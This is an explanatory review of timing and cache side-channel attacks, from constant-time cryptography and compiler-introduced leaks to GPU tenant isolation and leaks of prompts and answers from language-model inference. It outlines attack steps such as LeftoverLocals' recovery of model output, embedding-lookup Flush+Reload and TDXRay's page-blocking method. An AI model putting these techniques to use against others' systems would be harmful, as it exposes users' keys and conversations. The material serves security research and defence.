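Only the provider can divide a shared cache between tenants. But programmers can protect their own code, wherever it runs, by making it constant-time. The name is slightly misleading, because a constant-time program may still take longer for a longer message or on a busy machine. The rule has three parts:

1. The program must not branch on a secret, so a secret never decides which instructions run next.
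2. The program must not use a secret to choose a memory address.
3. The program must not give a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs, such as division on many processors.

### Rewriting square-and-multiply

Square-and-multiply breaks the first part of the rule because it multiplies only when a bit of the secret exponent is 1:

    r = 1
    for each bit of e, from left to right:
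        r = r × r mod n
        if bit = 1:
            r = r × b mod n

The constant-time version always multiplies, then uses a mask to keep or discard the product:

    r = 1
    for each bit of e, from left to right:
        r = r × r mod n
        t = r × b mod n
        mask = 0 − bit
        r = (t AND mask) OR (r AND NOT mask)

In a processor's arithmetic, 0 − 1 gives a number whose binary digits are all 1. Suppose the old value r is 0110 and the product t is 1010. If the bit is 1, the mask is 1111 and the last line gives 1010. If the bit is 0, the mask is 0000 and the last line gives 0110. The program runs the same instructions and uses the same addresses in both cases.

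For e = 13, the new loop squares and then multiplies in each of its four rounds, as it would for any other four-bit exponent. A random 2,048-bit exponent contains about 1,024 ones, so the rewrite increases the number of operations by about a third, from about 3,072 to 4,096.

The loop must also run the same number of times for every key, so the program pads short exponents with zeros. The multiplication and remainder routines must follow the rule too. Brumley and Boneh's attack on a web server exploited timing differences inside such routines. To read one entry of a 16-entry table, a constant-time program reads all 16 and uses masks to keep the one it needs.

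### From Kocher's warning to verified libraries

Kocher's 1996 paper listed branches, cache hits, and multiplication and division instructions as sources of timing differences. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kocher also warned about compiler optimizations in that paper.

AES needed a new kind of implementation because its fast versions used secret bytes to look up table entries. One solution is bitslicing, which rearranges the data so that each register holds the same bit position from many bytes. The program then calculates the table's output for all those bytes at once, using operations such as AND and XOR. Processor makers later added instructions that perform a whole round of AES in hardware, without a table in memory.

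In 2010 Langley released ctgrind, a small modification of the memory checker Valgrind, to help programmers check their code. Valgrind warns when a program branches on uninitialized memory or uses it as an address. With ctgrind, the programmer marks the secret key as uninitialized, so the same warnings reveal violations of the first two parts of the rule. Another tool, dudect, runs the program many times on different inputs and tests statistically whether the running times differ.

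*These results must be false*, by Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, explains that these tools offer different guarantees. A tool like ctgrind can find leaks only in code that runs during the test, and a statistical test guarantees nothing. Formal analysis can prove that a program has no leaks for any input, but the proof covers only the kinds of leak included in its model. EverCrypt, a library with such proofs, supplies code to the Firefox browser and the WireGuard VPN.

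### Why developers didn't use the tools

Cryptographic libraries kept leaking even though tools existed to detect side-channel vulnerabilities. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection*, Geimer and colleagues (2023) suggest that the tools may have missed the leaks or that developers may not have used the tools.

*They're not that hard to mitigate* (Jancar, Fourné and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 well-known cryptographic libraries. All 44 knew about timing attacks, but only 33 had heard of any tool that checks code for timing leaks, 19 had tried one, and 17 were using one. Developers of six libraries reported testing for timing leaks automatically in their regular builds. Actual use may have been lower, because the researchers invited 201 people and those who cared about timing attacks were probably more likely to answer.

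The most common reason for not trying a known tool was lack of time or other resources, which 26 developers mentioned. Others described tools that were hard to install or that nobody maintained. Developers were least likely to use formal analysis, although many wanted its guarantees. Of the 36 who rated every type of tool, five were likely to use it, compared with 21 for a tool like ctgrind. One developer considered testing unnecessary because the whole library was designed to be constant-time.

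In the follow-up study, Fourné and colleagues gave six tools to 24 students with training in cryptography and found none that was easy to use. One of the tools took 0.38 seconds to analyze the same code that took another 225 seconds, and a developer who has to wait nearly four minutes is unlikely to run the check after every change.

### Compilers that put the branch back

One developer in the survey called constant-time code "an endless arms race against the compiler." A compiler may choose any processor instructions that produce the right result, and running time isn't part of the result. If the compiler recognizes that a masked select does the same thing as an "if" statement, it can replace the select with a branch.

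In *Breaking Bad* (2024), Schneider, Lain and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions and settings of GCC and LLVM, the two most common compiler families. They then ran each program in an emulator with different secret keys but the same random numbers, and compared the instructions and memory addresses used in each run. After excluding known leaks in the source code, they found a secret-dependent branch in 429 of 5,716 compiled libraries (7.5%) and a secret-dependent memory access in 368 (6.4%).

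In LLVM, the problem often starts when a stage that simplifies arithmetic replaces the mask with a general "select" instruction. A later stage translates that instruction for the particular processor. On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, the result is often a conditional move, which copies a value only if a condition holds, without branching. On RISC-V and 32-bit Intel processors, it can be a branch. This happened to code from HACL\*, a library whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks.

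Common server processors had fewer problems, but still had some. When compiling BearSSL's code for raising a number to a secret power for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, LLVM used a conditional move to choose an address instead of a value. The program then read from that address, which breaks the second part of the rule.

The experiment included rare processors and unusual settings, so the 7.5% is not the share of deployed libraries that leak. Schneider and colleagues also didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the leaks. But they ran each test only eight times and kept the random numbers fixed, so they would have missed leaks of a signature's secret nonce, like the one in the Google Cloud Run attack. Turning off optimization reduced the number of leaks but didn't eliminate them, so programmers have to check the compiled program. *DALC-CT* (2026), a tool that analyzes traces of low-level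 code, is designed to do this.

### KyberSlash: a division that takes longer for some secrets

Kyber is an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US government has standardized it as ML-KEM. Its official code avoided secret-dependent branches and addresses, but it divided secret numbers by 3,329. Compilers usually turn division by a fixed number into multiplication, which is faster and on most processors takes the same time for all inputs. But GCC generally keeps the division when it is set to make the program as small as possible.

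On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer, dividing by 3,329 took 20 cycles longer once the number being divided reached 3,329. To exploit this, Bernstein and colleagues sent specially chosen messages for decryption. These messages made one of the numbers in the calculation equal to

208 − 72s (mod 3,329),

where s is a secret part of the key between −3 and 3. The program doubles this number, adds 1,664 and divides by 3,329. If s is 3, the number is −8, which wraps around to 3,321, so the program divides 8,306 and the division is slow. If s is 2, it divides only 1,792, and for smaller values of s it never divides more than 2,512, so the division is fast. A slow decryption therefore reveals that s is 3. The attacker tests for the other values by replacing 72 with other numbers.

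The attack recovered the whole key in all ten trials, each taking about two to three and a half hours. A second attack used a different division and recovered a key from a microcontroller in about four minutes, also in all ten trials. Both targets were simple devices, not cloud servers. But GCC also produced variable-time divisions for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors when it optimized for size.

Ordinary ctgrind checks would have missed this leak because they flag only branches and memory addresses that depend on secret data. Bernstein and colleagues extended Valgrind to flag variable-time instructions too, ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations, and found other potential leaks. So both explanations that Geimer and colleagues considered were partly right.

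### GoFetch and Hertzbleed: leaks from correct instructions

KyberSlash broke the third part of the rule. Two other attacks worked on programs that followed all three.

*GoFetch*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, describes an attack that exploits a prefetcher, a part of the processor that loads data into the cache before a program requests it. Most prefetchers predict the next address from the addresses a program has already used. The prefetcher in many Apple processors also examines the data. If a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher may load whatever is stored there, even if the program never uses the value as an address.

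Suppose an attacker chooses an input for which t, in the masked select above, looks like an address and r doesn't. The program performs the same steps for both values of the key bit, but keeps t only if the bit is 1. In that case, the prefetcher may load the line at that address, and the attacker can detect the change in the cache. *GoFetch* reports that attacks based on this principle extracted keys from OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the Go language's RSA code, Kyber, and the signature method Dilithium. The same researchers published follow-up work on a similar prefetcher in Intel processors in December 2024.

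The Hertzbleed attack exploits changes in the processor's clock speed. The power a calculation uses depends partly on the numbers involved, and a processor that reaches its power limit slows its clock. The same instructions can therefore take longer for some numbers than for others, even when they use the same number of cycles. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues found in *Hertzbleed* that this lets an attacker learn about power use from timing alone.

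One addition is too short to change the clock speed, which adjusts over milliseconds. The researchers therefore found inputs for SIKE, another method designed to withstand quantum computers, that made thousands of operations use more or less power depending on whether a guess about one key bit was correct. This let them extract the full key through remote timing, even though the SIKE code was constant-time. Defenses slowed Cloudflare's and Microsoft's versions by 5% and 11%, according to Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022). A mathematical attack broke SIKE later that year.

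### What processor makers promise

For a long time, programmers had to learn from manuals or their own measurements which instructions took a fixed time, and neither source guaranteed anything about the next generation of processors. Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) introduced a more formal guarantee. It lists instructions whose running time does not depend on the values they process, and describes a setting, DOITM, that must be enabled on newer processors for the guarantee to hold. Arm has a similar setting called Data Independent Timing (DIT).

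LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that neither setting is on by default. Linux turns on Arm's setting while the kernel runs, but not for ordinary programs. A reply on the Linux kernel mailing list confirmed that Intel's setting applies to all the listed instructions, even simple ones such as XOR. XOR doesn't necessarily leak on current processors, but on those that have the setting, Intel doesn't promise that XOR takes a fixed time while the setting is off. LinuxSecurity's *Intel's "DOITM" Security Feature Not Intended For Always-On Use* reports that the setting slowed programs only slightly at the time, but that Intel did not mean it to stay on permanently.

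The contract covers only the listed instructions. Programmers must still avoid secret-dependent branches and memory addresses themselves. A fixed number of cycles doesn't prevent Hertzbleed, because each cycle takes longer when the clock slows down.

### Compiler support in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits proposed a new function for LLVM that tells the compiler to preserve a constant-time selection. In the rewritten loop, the programmer would replace the last two lines with

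    r = __builtin_ct_select(bit, t, r)

Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) explains that LLVM protects this operation through every stage of optimization, then compiles it to a conditional move on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, an equivalent instruction on 64-bit Arm processors, and mask arithmetic on others. In early tests at ETH Zurich, where the *Breaking Bad* study was also done, the selections stayed constant-time at every optimization level tested, and most cryptographic operations slowed very little.

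The function was still under review in December 2025, and Alexandre was still revising the part for 64-bit Arm processors in May 2026 (*Native ct.select support for ARM64*, 2026). The function covers only selection, so it would not have prevented KyberSlash. Trail of Bits plans to add constant-time arithmetic later.

Constant-time code can still leak a secret when the processor speculatively executes past a bounds check. *VellSSLH* (November 2026) adds protection against this attack, Spectre variant 1, to constant-time C programs. The programmer labels each input as public or secret, and the compiler works out where the program needs protection. It inserts code that tracks whether the processor is on a wrongly predicted path and, if so, keeps secrets from leaking. The project's machine-checked proofs cover LLVM's intermediate language but not its translation into processor instructions, so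 in principle that later stage could still introduce a leak.

### Why the method suited cryptography

Constant-time code remains the standard way to protect keys from ordinary timing attacks, partly because cryptography is unusually easy to write this way. Only a few short routines use a key, so an expert can inspect their compiled instructions one at a time. Much of the internet gets these routines from a small number of open-source libraries, so a careful rewrite by one team protects many users.

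Cryptographic secrets are also short and easy to identify. A function that encrypts with AES receives the key as a separate input of 16 to 32 bytes, and the programmer can mark those bytes as secret for a tool like ctgrind. Most programs don't separate secret and public data this clearly.

Constant-time code adds less overhead when inputs have a fixed size. AES with a 128-bit key always processes 16 bytes in ten rounds, so there is little variation to hide. Even cryptographers have trouble when sizes vary. The Lucky Thirteen attack exploited padding whose length was secret, and a developer surveyed by Jancar and colleagues warned that older functions for large numbers probably leak because managing the numbers' lengths is complicated.

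A program can hide a choice by doing the work for every possible choice, but this is practical only when there are few possibilities. Hiding which entry it needs from a 16-entry table takes 16 reads instead of one. Hiding which of a million records it needs would take a million reads for every request.

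## What tenants share on GPUs that serve language models

The GPUs that run language models work differently from the processors attacked in the research described so far. What one customer can learn about another depends on how they share the hardware. Some customers rent whole GPUs, others rent part of one and run their own code on it, and most people only send prompts to a model that a company hosts.

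### Three ways to share

The table applies the five conditions for a side-channel attack to each arrangement.

| Condition | Whole GPUs | Part of a GPU | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | The host's processor, memory and connections between devices | The same, plus any part of the GPU that the provider leaves undivided | Queues, batches and sometimes the KV cache |
| Getting beside the victim | The provider must put both tenants on one host | The provider must put both on one GPU | The gateway must send both requests to one instance |
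| Behavior that depends on a secret | Which program runs, and when it moves data | The same, plus its pattern of work on the GPU | The length of prompts and answers, and text that repeats an earlier prompt |
| Clock | Processor cycles | Processor cycles | Response times over the network |
| Repetition | Constant, while both tenants stay | Constant, while both tenants stay | One measurement per request |
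| Classic attacks | Prime+Probe and transient execution on the host's processor, bus contention | The same, plus Prime+Probe on the GPU | Remote timing |

A tenant that doesn't share its GPUs still needs a CPU to send them work, and other tenants may share that CPU's last-level cache. Users who only send prompts don't run code on the machine, so they are limited to remote timing attacks. If the service also runs programs for its users, such as code the model wrote, those users become tenants of the machine that runs those programs.

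For users who can only send prompts, the gateway's routing determines whose requests share an instance with theirs, much as virtual-machine placement determines who shares a server in the cloud. Suppose a service has 200 instances and the gateway picks one at random for each request. An attacker's request then has a 0.5% chance of reaching the same instance as the victim's. If the attacker sends 200 requests at once, the chance that at least one reaches that instance is 63% (1 − 0.995^200), but the attacker doesn't know which one did. The attacker also loses the position when that request ends, whereas a virtual machine stays beside the victim for as long as the attacker pays for it.

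Patterns in the routing would help the attacker, as patterns in EC2's scheduler did. If a gateway sends prompts that begin the same way to the same instance, an attacker who guesses how the victim's prompt begins can reach the victim's instance by sending a prompt with the same beginning.

### How a GPU differs from an ordinary processor

NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU introduced in 2022, has 132 streaming multiprocessors, which are roughly comparable to processor cores. Each runs threads in groups of 32. Each multiprocessor has its own first-level cache, but they all share a 50-megabyte second-level cache, which is the GPU's last level of cache. A program on the host gives the GPU work by launching short functions called kernels, which are unrelated to the operating system's kernel.

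*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) called Prime+Probe "virtually impossible" on GPUs because thousands of threads use the second-level cache at once. An attacker who finds a line missing can't easily tell which thread displaced it. The paper also pointed out that the threads in a group move through a program together. When an "if" statement sends some threads one way and some the other, the group runs both branches, which hides the choice. An attacker could still see the choice if all 32 threads in the group make the same one.

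By default, programs take turns on an NVIDIA GPU. When a program's turn comes, it can look for traces the previous program left in the caches and measure how long that program's turn lasted. It can't measure how busy the previous program kept the memory, because it was waiting at the time. Two optional features let programs run at the same time. Multi-Process Service lets kernels from different programs share the multiprocessors, while Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each tenant a separate part of the hardware.

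GPU makers publish little about how their products work. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, contrast the "few short tables" that NVIDIA provides with the volumes of documentation on ordinary processors' instructions. Huerta and Cruz (2025), in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, note that most academic research relies on core designs more than 15 years old. They worked out the current design by experiment, but their improved simulator's estimates of running time were still off by about 14% on average. The lack of documentation slows attackers but also makes a provider's security claims hard to check.

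### Transient execution on GPUs

When Spectre and Meltdown became public in January 2018, NVIDIA said it believed its GPU hardware was "immune to the reported security issue," according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA races to patch GPU Drivers for Spectre and Meltdown* (2018). NVIDIA still updated its drivers, which run on the host's processor. Its statement applied only to the attacks known that month, so it can't be taken as a guarantee against later ones.

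The design of GPUs makes the claim plausible. When one group of threads has to wait for memory, a multiprocessor switches to another group, so it has less need to guess what a program will do next. Naghibijouybari and colleagues wrote that attacks based on branch prediction are unavailable on GPUs. Huerta and Cruz found that NVIDIA's compiler handles much of the tracking of dependencies between instructions. They also think the cores load instructions ahead of time, but a core can load an instruction early without executing it early.

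*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier GPU attacks that used caches, arithmetic units, memory, performance counters and scheduling. None of these attacks used transient execution. This is weaker evidence that GPUs are safe from transient execution attacks than it would be for an ordinary processor, because fewer researchers have looked for them on GPUs and the hardware is poorly documented.

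### From performance counters to Prime+Probe

Naghibijouybari and colleagues measured a GPU's overall activity instead of single cache sets. In one attack, a program repeatedly checked how much GPU memory was free. Web browsers take up GPU memory in a pattern that depends on the page, and a classifier trained on these patterns recognized 200 websites with about 90% precision.

In another attack, the attacker's program ran beside a small neural network during training and read performance counters, which record events such as cache misses. A program can read only its own counters, but the victim's work changes them by pushing the program's data out of the cache. From these readings, a classifier determined the size of the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536 neurons, with 88.6% precision. These results come from a desktop graphics card, although the researchers confirmed the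 leaks on two other NVIDIA models.

The researchers found an effective defense in rounding the amount of free memory to multiples of four megabytes and limiting how often a program could ask for it. Precision in identifying 50 websites fell to almost 4%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020) reports that NVIDIA responded with a security bulletin and a driver patch. NVIDIA had planned to let administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters.

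Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, then showed that Prime+Probe was possible after all. They used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server whose eight GPUs are connected by fast links called NVLink. Each GPU's second-level cache holds data from that GPU's own memory, even when another GPU reads it. An attacker on one GPU can therefore reserve memory on another, read it over NVLink and fill chosen sets of the other GPU's cache without running any code there. Access times ranged from about 250 cycles for a hit on the attacker's own GPU to more than 850 for a miss on the other GPU, and hits and misses formed separate clusters.

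Two cooperating programs used this method to send 3.95 megabytes per second between GPUs, with a 1.3% error rate. An attacker using it as a side channel identified which of six programs was running on the other GPU in 99.91% of 7,200 test recordings, after training on the same six programs. In a preliminary test on neural networks, the average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in the hidden layer to 10,197 with 512. The machine was otherwise quiet during the experiments. They recovered the broad pattern of a program's memory use, which is much less detailed than the key-dependent table lookups that Prime+Probe reveals on ordinary processors.

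Dividing each GPU between tenants might not stop this attack, because the attacker runs on another GPU. But the attacker must reserve memory on the victim's GPU, which a virtual machine can't do if it can reach only its own tenant's GPUs.

The links can leak information without such access. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bridge*, identified applications from congestion on NVLink and used that congestion to send 45.5 kilobits per second between two GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) also used counters that record NVLink traffic, and one of its attacks worked across virtual machines. Renting every linked GPU in a server keeps other tenants off those links.

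Other researchers have attacked programs on the same GPU. *INVALIDATE+COMPARE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a cache-maintenance instruction instead of a timer, so removing the timer would not stop the attack. Jin, Guo and Zhang used Prime+Probe on the address-translation buffers of virtualized NVIDIA GPUs to attack one virtual machine from another.

### LeftoverLocals: reading memory that nobody cleared

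LeftoverLocals exposed a language model's answers without measuring timing. Each GPU multiprocessor has a small, fast local memory for data that a kernel uses repeatedly. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that some GPUs don't clear this memory between kernels. An attacker's kernel can then read what the previous kernel left there, even if the earlier kernel belonged to another user or ran in another container.

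They demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 multiprocessors with 65,536 bytes of local memory each. One kernel can therefore read up to

84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 megabytes.

The victim's model had about 33 layers, so a single query exposed about 181 megabytes. The attacker reconstructs the answer as follows:

1. They identify the model from fragments of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and download a copy. This requires a publicly available model.
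2. They watch for the input to the model's last layer. It takes up only four kilobytes, so all of it fits in local memory.
3. They combine that input with the last layer's weights from their own copy, which gives the next token of the victim's answer.

The recovered text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to understand. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers replaced one of the victim program's routines with their own, which kept the whole input in local memory. They believe a more complex attack would work on the original routine.

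Sorensen and Khlaaf tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it on some Imagination GPUs too. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were unaffected. The researchers thought large clouds were probably safe because cloud providers seldom let customers share a GPU without dividing it, but the researchers could not confirm this.

As with Meltdown, constant-time code is no defense, and neither is a coarse clock. The GPU has to clear local memory before anyone else's kernel runs. One driver for AMD GPUs cleared it in a separate kernel, so an attacker's kernel could still run before the clearing kernel. Other isolation failures can be worse. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes an attack, GPUBreach, that took over an entire test machine in under 20 seconds.

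### What MIG divides

NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020 with the A100. It splits a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own multiprocessors, memory controllers, memory channels and part of the second-level cache. MIG divides this cache between instances, as way partitioning divides an ordinary processor's last-level cache. The H100 has a second version of MIG, designed to support stronger protection for tenants' data.

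Researchers first looked for parts that the partitions still shared, as they had with ordinary processors. On the A100's generation of GPUs, instances shared an address-translation buffer. An attacker could use it to identify a neighbor's neural network, but only while the neighbor was loading it, and NVIDIA says it has fixed the problem on the H100's generation. All instances also share the connection to the host. An attacker can learn a lot from it during training, or when a model is too large for the GPU's memory, but little when a model that fits is answering prompts. *PAGE404* (2026) cites a newer attack between instances, called Migraine, that exploits competition over page faults.

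### Behind Bars: a signal that crosses the partitions

Gu and colleagues tested the second-level cache, which MIG does divide. They created two instances on an H100, filled every cache set in one and ran various kinds of work in the other. In 1,000 repetitions, ordinary reads and writes never evicted a line from the neighboring instance, so Prime+Probe on this cache doesn't work between instances. The one exception is that when a program shuts down its connection to the GPU, the GPU empties the cache in every instance, but this happens too rarely to help an attacker much.

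A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a thread's earlier memory operations finish before its later ones begin. The researchers also ran NVIDIA's profiling tool in one instance, on a program that did nothing but count. The tool recorded about 42,000 barriers when a program in the other instance launched kernels, compared with about 1,000 when that other instance was idle. The researchers think that the GPU driver issues barriers at each launch, and that these trigger work in every instance's part of the cache.

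The profiling tool normally requires special privileges, so an attacker needs another way to detect the barriers. Ordinary reads slowed by 0.6% on average when the neighbor launched kernels, but single measurements varied too much to be reliable. Gu and colleagues found an undocumented type of read that slowed by a much steadier 0.7%, or about 11 cycles out of roughly 1,570. The GPU's many threads make a victim's accesses hard to tell apart, but they also let the attacker reduce noise by running these reads on around 12,000 threads in parallel and averaging their times.

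Language models launch kernels frequently. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, launched about 19,000 while answering one prompt. Kernels take longer during prefill than during decode, so their launches are further apart. An attacker can use this spacing to tell when prefill ends and decode begins, and can estimate the number of tokens from how long each phase lasts.

The table gives the results on the H100. The F1 score combines a classifier's false alarms and misses into one number, and a perfect score is 100%.

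| What the attacker inferred | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was running | 20 small models, 300 recordings each | F1 score of 94.3% |
| Number of output tokens | GPT-Neo 1.3B, answers of 30 to 100 tokens | Exact number in 97.4% of cases |
| Number of input tokens | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Over 90% accuracy, in steps of about 15 tokens |
| Which of 20 known prompts the user sent | A mixture-of-experts model, prompts of equal length | F1 score of 99% |

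Random guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time. Input length was harder to measure because the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, in a step called prefill, so a few more tokens add little time. On Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was so short that the input length was very difficult to estimate.

The last result concerns more than length. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to one of several subnetworks, and how it distributes the tokens affects the pattern of launches. But the researchers had chosen prompts whose tokens the model would distribute differently, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could recognize arbitrary text.

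The token counts also depend on the victim's instance handling one request at a time. If it batches several, the attacker can see when answers finish but can't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent a small part of a GPU are likely to run one request at a time. Large services that batch requests from many users have less reason to use MIG.

The researchers used their own machines and tested models with at most about three billion weights. They put the attacker and victim on the same GPU themselves, so they did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get onto a victim's GPU in a cloud. In the main tests, nobody else was using the GPU. When two other programs also launched kernels, the rate at which two cooperating programs could communicate fell from 1.57 to between 0.77 and 0.93 kilobits per second. The researchers did not repeat the language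 model tests with other programs running.

The attack also works on the H200, but not on the older A100 and A30, where kernel launches don't trigger the barriers. A customer with a spare instance could issue barriers from it at random to mask the signal. Combining many short kernels into fewer long ones would also reveal less, but this is difficult when the software relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

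Gu and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret for three months and gave them no details of any fix for the H100's generation. It said its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances more strongly, which weakens the signal relative to the noise but doesn't necessarily prevent the attack. AMD has a similar feature, which the researchers couldn't test. After an internal investigation, AMD planned to advise customers to keep following its existing guidance on side channels.

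### NVIDIA's claims for confidential computing

In NVIDIA's confidential computing, a virtual machine protected even from the cloud provider gets one or more whole GPUs, or a single MIG instance. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA claims in a white paper that this design mitigates cache attacks. For whole GPUs, the claim is plausible for attacks by other tenants, because no other tenant uses the same second-level cache.

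The claim is more doubtful for MIG instances, because barriers cross the partitions on the same H100 hardware. NVIDIA disables its profiling tool in confidential mode, but the attack needs only timing measurements. Encrypting a tenant's data would not by itself hide when the tenant launches kernels. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG in confidential mode because NVIDIA had not yet released the required driver.

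Outsiders also have trouble checking the rest of the design. NVIDIA has not published full specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct how the system works from scattered sources and experiments. Customers who rely on the system must therefore trust NVIDIA's claims about much of its security.

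## Which parts of language-model inference depend on the input

A side channel can reveal a prompt only through steps whose instructions, memory addresses or running time change with the prompt. Most of a language model's arithmetic doesn't change in this way, so it nearly satisfies the constant-time rule that cryptographers follow. The surrounding steps do, and researchers have used several of them to recover prompts and answers.

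### One request, step by step

The table lists, in order, the steps a typical system takes to process a question. "No" means the step does the same work for any text with the same number of tokens.

| Step | What happens | Does it depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | A program on the host's processor looks up pieces of the question in tables to split it into tokens | Yes, in the addresses it reads |
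| Embedding lookup | The model fetches one row of numbers for each token | Yes, in which rows it reads |
| Attention and dense layers | The GPU multiplies matrices | No |
| Expert routing (some models) | The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts | Yes, in which weights it uses and how many tokens each expert gets |
| Scoring | The GPU calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary | No |
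| Sampling | The service picks the next token, often from a shortlist of likely ones | Partly, in the length of the shortlist and the position of the choice |
| Detokenization | A program on the host looks up the text for that token | Yes, in the address it reads |
| Stopping | The model repeats the steps from embedding onward until it produces an end marker | Yes, in the number of repetitions |

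In a dense layer, multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 16.8 million multiplications, whether the token is "gout" or "gold". The program reads every weight in the same order for both tokens.

Speed-up methods such as speculative decoding and prefix caching can make even these fixed steps vary. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model guesses four tokens and each has a 90% chance of being right, a pass yields 4.1 tokens on average, compared with 1.9 if the chance is 50%. Predictable text therefore arrives about twice as fast as surprising text.

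### Matrix multiplication hides the prompt but not the model

In *Cache Telepathy* (2020), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas used cache attacks to work out the architecture of image-recognition networks running on an ordinary processor. They monitored the matrix-multiplication functions in a software library. Such a library cuts a large matrix into blocks that fit in the cache and processes one block per round, so counting the rounds reveals the matrix's size. If a block covers 500 rows, a matrix with 2,000 rows takes four rounds and one with 4,000 takes eight. For the VGG-16 network, the attack reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 5.4 trillion to 16.

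The number of rounds depends only on the matrix sizes, which the model's designers chose in advance. Inputs of the same size therefore produce the same trace, though the trace still differs between models. To hide the architecture as well, an operator would have to pad every layer to a common size, so a small model would cost as much to run as the largest model it could be mistaken for. The attack on NVIDIA's partitioned GPUs exploited a similar difference to identify models by their kernel launches. Operators of openly published models lose little from such leaks, since anyone can look up the architecture.

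The protection for inputs assumes that multiplication takes the same time for all numbers, but some hardware doesn't work this way. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2026) describes a side channel in some Intel processors, where the timing of the AMX matrix unit depends on the values it processes. Hertzbleed showed that power limits can have a similar effect on ordinary instructions.

### Embedding lookups on a shared machine

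An embedding table stores its rows in order of token number. If each row is 8,192 bytes, the row for token 9,259 starts 75,849,728 bytes into the table. An attacker who shares the memory that holds the model file can use Flush+Reload on that address to detect when the victim's model looks up the token. The attack can also reveal answers, because the model looks up each token it generates before producing the next one.

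In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) tested this on a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics card. Their attack program ran on the same processor as the victim's and could read the same copy of the model file. It could not monitor all of the roughly 128,000 rows because the model's other data soon pushed each row out of the cache. Monitoring about 200 rows at a time worked best.

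With a single observation, the attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens in ordinary English answers and 80% to 90% of an API key, a password that programs use. The key was easier to recover because its random hexadecimal digits use only a small part of the vocabulary. When watching 250 tokens, the attacker needed 15 exchanges that repeated the key to recover all of it. But an attacker may be able to guess the last few digits instead. If three digits are missing and their positions are known, only 16³ = 4,096 possibilities remain.

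### Text output on a local machine

If the whole model fits in the GPU's memory, the processor doesn't read the embedding table, and this attack fails. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) instead attacked the conversion of tokens to text, which normally runs on the processor. The table for this step is in the victim's private memory, so they had to use Prime+Probe. They watched the first-level cache, which has only 64 sets. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 500 share each set, and a single measurement identified the right token less than 1% of the time.

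The researchers got around this in three steps:

1. They used Flush+Reload on the tokenizer's program code, which operating systems share between programs, to find out when a lookup was about to happen. They then probed the cache at that moment.
2. They sorted the measurements into 64 groups, so that an answer became a sequence of group numbers.
3. They trained a language model to translate these sequences into text. Many tokens fit each number, but far fewer sentences fit a whole sequence.

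The attacker first has to learn the particular server's patterns by sending it prompts. About 250 special prompts were enough, and the process took six minutes. The patterns change when the server restarts.

For general chat, another language model judged that the attack had recovered the meaning of 84% to 87% of full answers from Phi-3-mini and 57% to 75% of those from Llama-3, which has a vocabulary four times as large. The judge was lenient, and counted as a success a reconstruction that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. These tests also combined recorded lookups with texts from public datasets. In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular program that carries out tasks for its user, the attack succeeded on 30% of answer openings, compared with 62% under controlled conditions.

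### Prompts inside a confidential virtual machine

*TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, describes an attack on tokenization inside a confidential virtual machine that used Intel TDX. The attacker controls the host, as a dishonest provider or someone who has broken into the hypervisor would. Intel excludes cache side channels from TDX's security guarantees.

The host can't read the tokenizer's tables, but it can block access to pages of the virtual machine's memory. The attack uses this ability as follows:

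1. The host blocks the pages that hold the token table. When the tokenizer reads one, the processor pauses the virtual machine and tells the host which page it needs.
2. The host unblocks that page and blocks another that the tokenizer always uses after a lookup.
3. When the tokenizer reaches the second page, the virtual machine pauses again. The host checks which lines of the first page are in the cache and so learns which entry the tokenizer read.

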